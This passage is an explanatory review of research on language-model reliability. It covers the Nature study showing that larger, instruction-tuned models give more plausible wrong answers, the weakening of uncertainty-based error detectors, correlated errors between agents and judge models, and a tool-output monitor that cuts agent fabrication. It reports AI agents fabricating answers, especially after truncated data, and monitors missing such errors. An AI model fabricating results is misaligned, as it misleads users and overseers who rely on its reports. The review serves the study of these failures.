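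Later training weakened that link. In Shen's tests, Qwen2.5-14B answered 78.5% of TruthfulQA questions correctly with less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters, although it chose from given answers, which is easier than writing one.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known study of the question. It tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM series, the smallest with 350 million parameters, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and changes to a given text. The researchers used 15 prompt wordings for each task and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

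Early models often avoided the question. Larger models with more training on instructions and human feedback were right more often, but they also gave plausible wrong answers much more often. They failed on easy questions too, so users could not identify a range of tasks where the models were reliable. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest level of difficulty. Larger and further-trained models were less sensitive to rewording, as Rabanser and colleagues later found for agents.

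The title attributes the problem to both size and training, but the study's figures point mainly to training. In pairs of BLOOM and LLaMA models with and without the additional training, the trained versions avoided fewer questions. Among the trained models, the most powerful were no better than the others at avoiding wrong answers, but there was no clear trend.

"Avoidance" is also a broad category, covering both refusals and text that has nothing to do with the question. An early model that rambled failed in an obvious way, which still helps the user, but it did not recognise the limits of its knowledge.

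Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who leads a research group on AI and society, told Science Media Centre Spain that the paper was very interesting and well executed. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Because the examples were hand-picked, they show that the problem had not disappeared, but not how common it was.

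A larger model does not always avoid fewer questions than a smaller one, as the results for the two Gemma 3 models on recent events show. The models in the *Nature* study also had no documents or tools, so the study's results apply only indirectly to systems that search.

### Who notices the errors that remain?

Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right, and the participants often overlooked errors on difficult questions. Co-author Wout Schellaert concludes in a press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (AlphaGalileo), that user supervision is not the solution, because people rely on the models too much. The participants' oversights are a good reason not to depend on human review alone, but they don't establish that people miss a larger share of a larger model's errors on the same questions.

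Error detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty may work less well on larger models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* tracked errors through long answers. After a model invents something, its measured uncertainty returns to normal within one token, but the risk of further errors lasts up to 23 times as long. During that period, a common detector that checks how much repeated answers differ in meaning raised an alarm about 30% less often, even though the text contained nearly four times as many fabrications. The share of error that the model's uncertainty can't reveal grew from 31% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 49% in one with 14 billion. These results apply to text written from memory.

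A second model is useful as a judge only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time and a judge misses 10% of errors. If the judge's misses are unrelated to the agent's errors, 1% of answers are wrong and unnoticed. If the judge tends to miss the same errors the agent makes, the figure can be close to 10%. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as they grow larger and more capable. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different developers gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Pan and colleagues describe an even stronger form of the problem, in which agents that run on the same model tend to fail together.

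Judges have far less trouble when they know the right answer. In the tests by Bandi and colleagues, three judges used the experts' lists of facts, which nobody has outside a benchmark. The pass rates they gave the same model differed by 2 to 5 percentage points, and the differences were about as large for the five best models as for the five worst.

The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built is closer to real use because it uses only the tool outputs. It reduced fabrication in all four models but helped the weaker ones most. Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct answers rose from 19% to 39%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its share of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The monitor relied partly on a model stronger than any of the agents, and a company already using the strongest available model would not have a stronger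 one for this role.

The best agent, DeepSeek-V4, also made mostly the kind of error that the monitor caught least, fabrication after truncated data. It fabricated in 5.5% of all runs but in 27.2% of those with truncated data. About 22 of its 29 fabrications (76%) followed truncated data, compared with about 31% for the other three models together. DeepSeek-V4 was still the safest of the four because it made far fewer such errors than the others.
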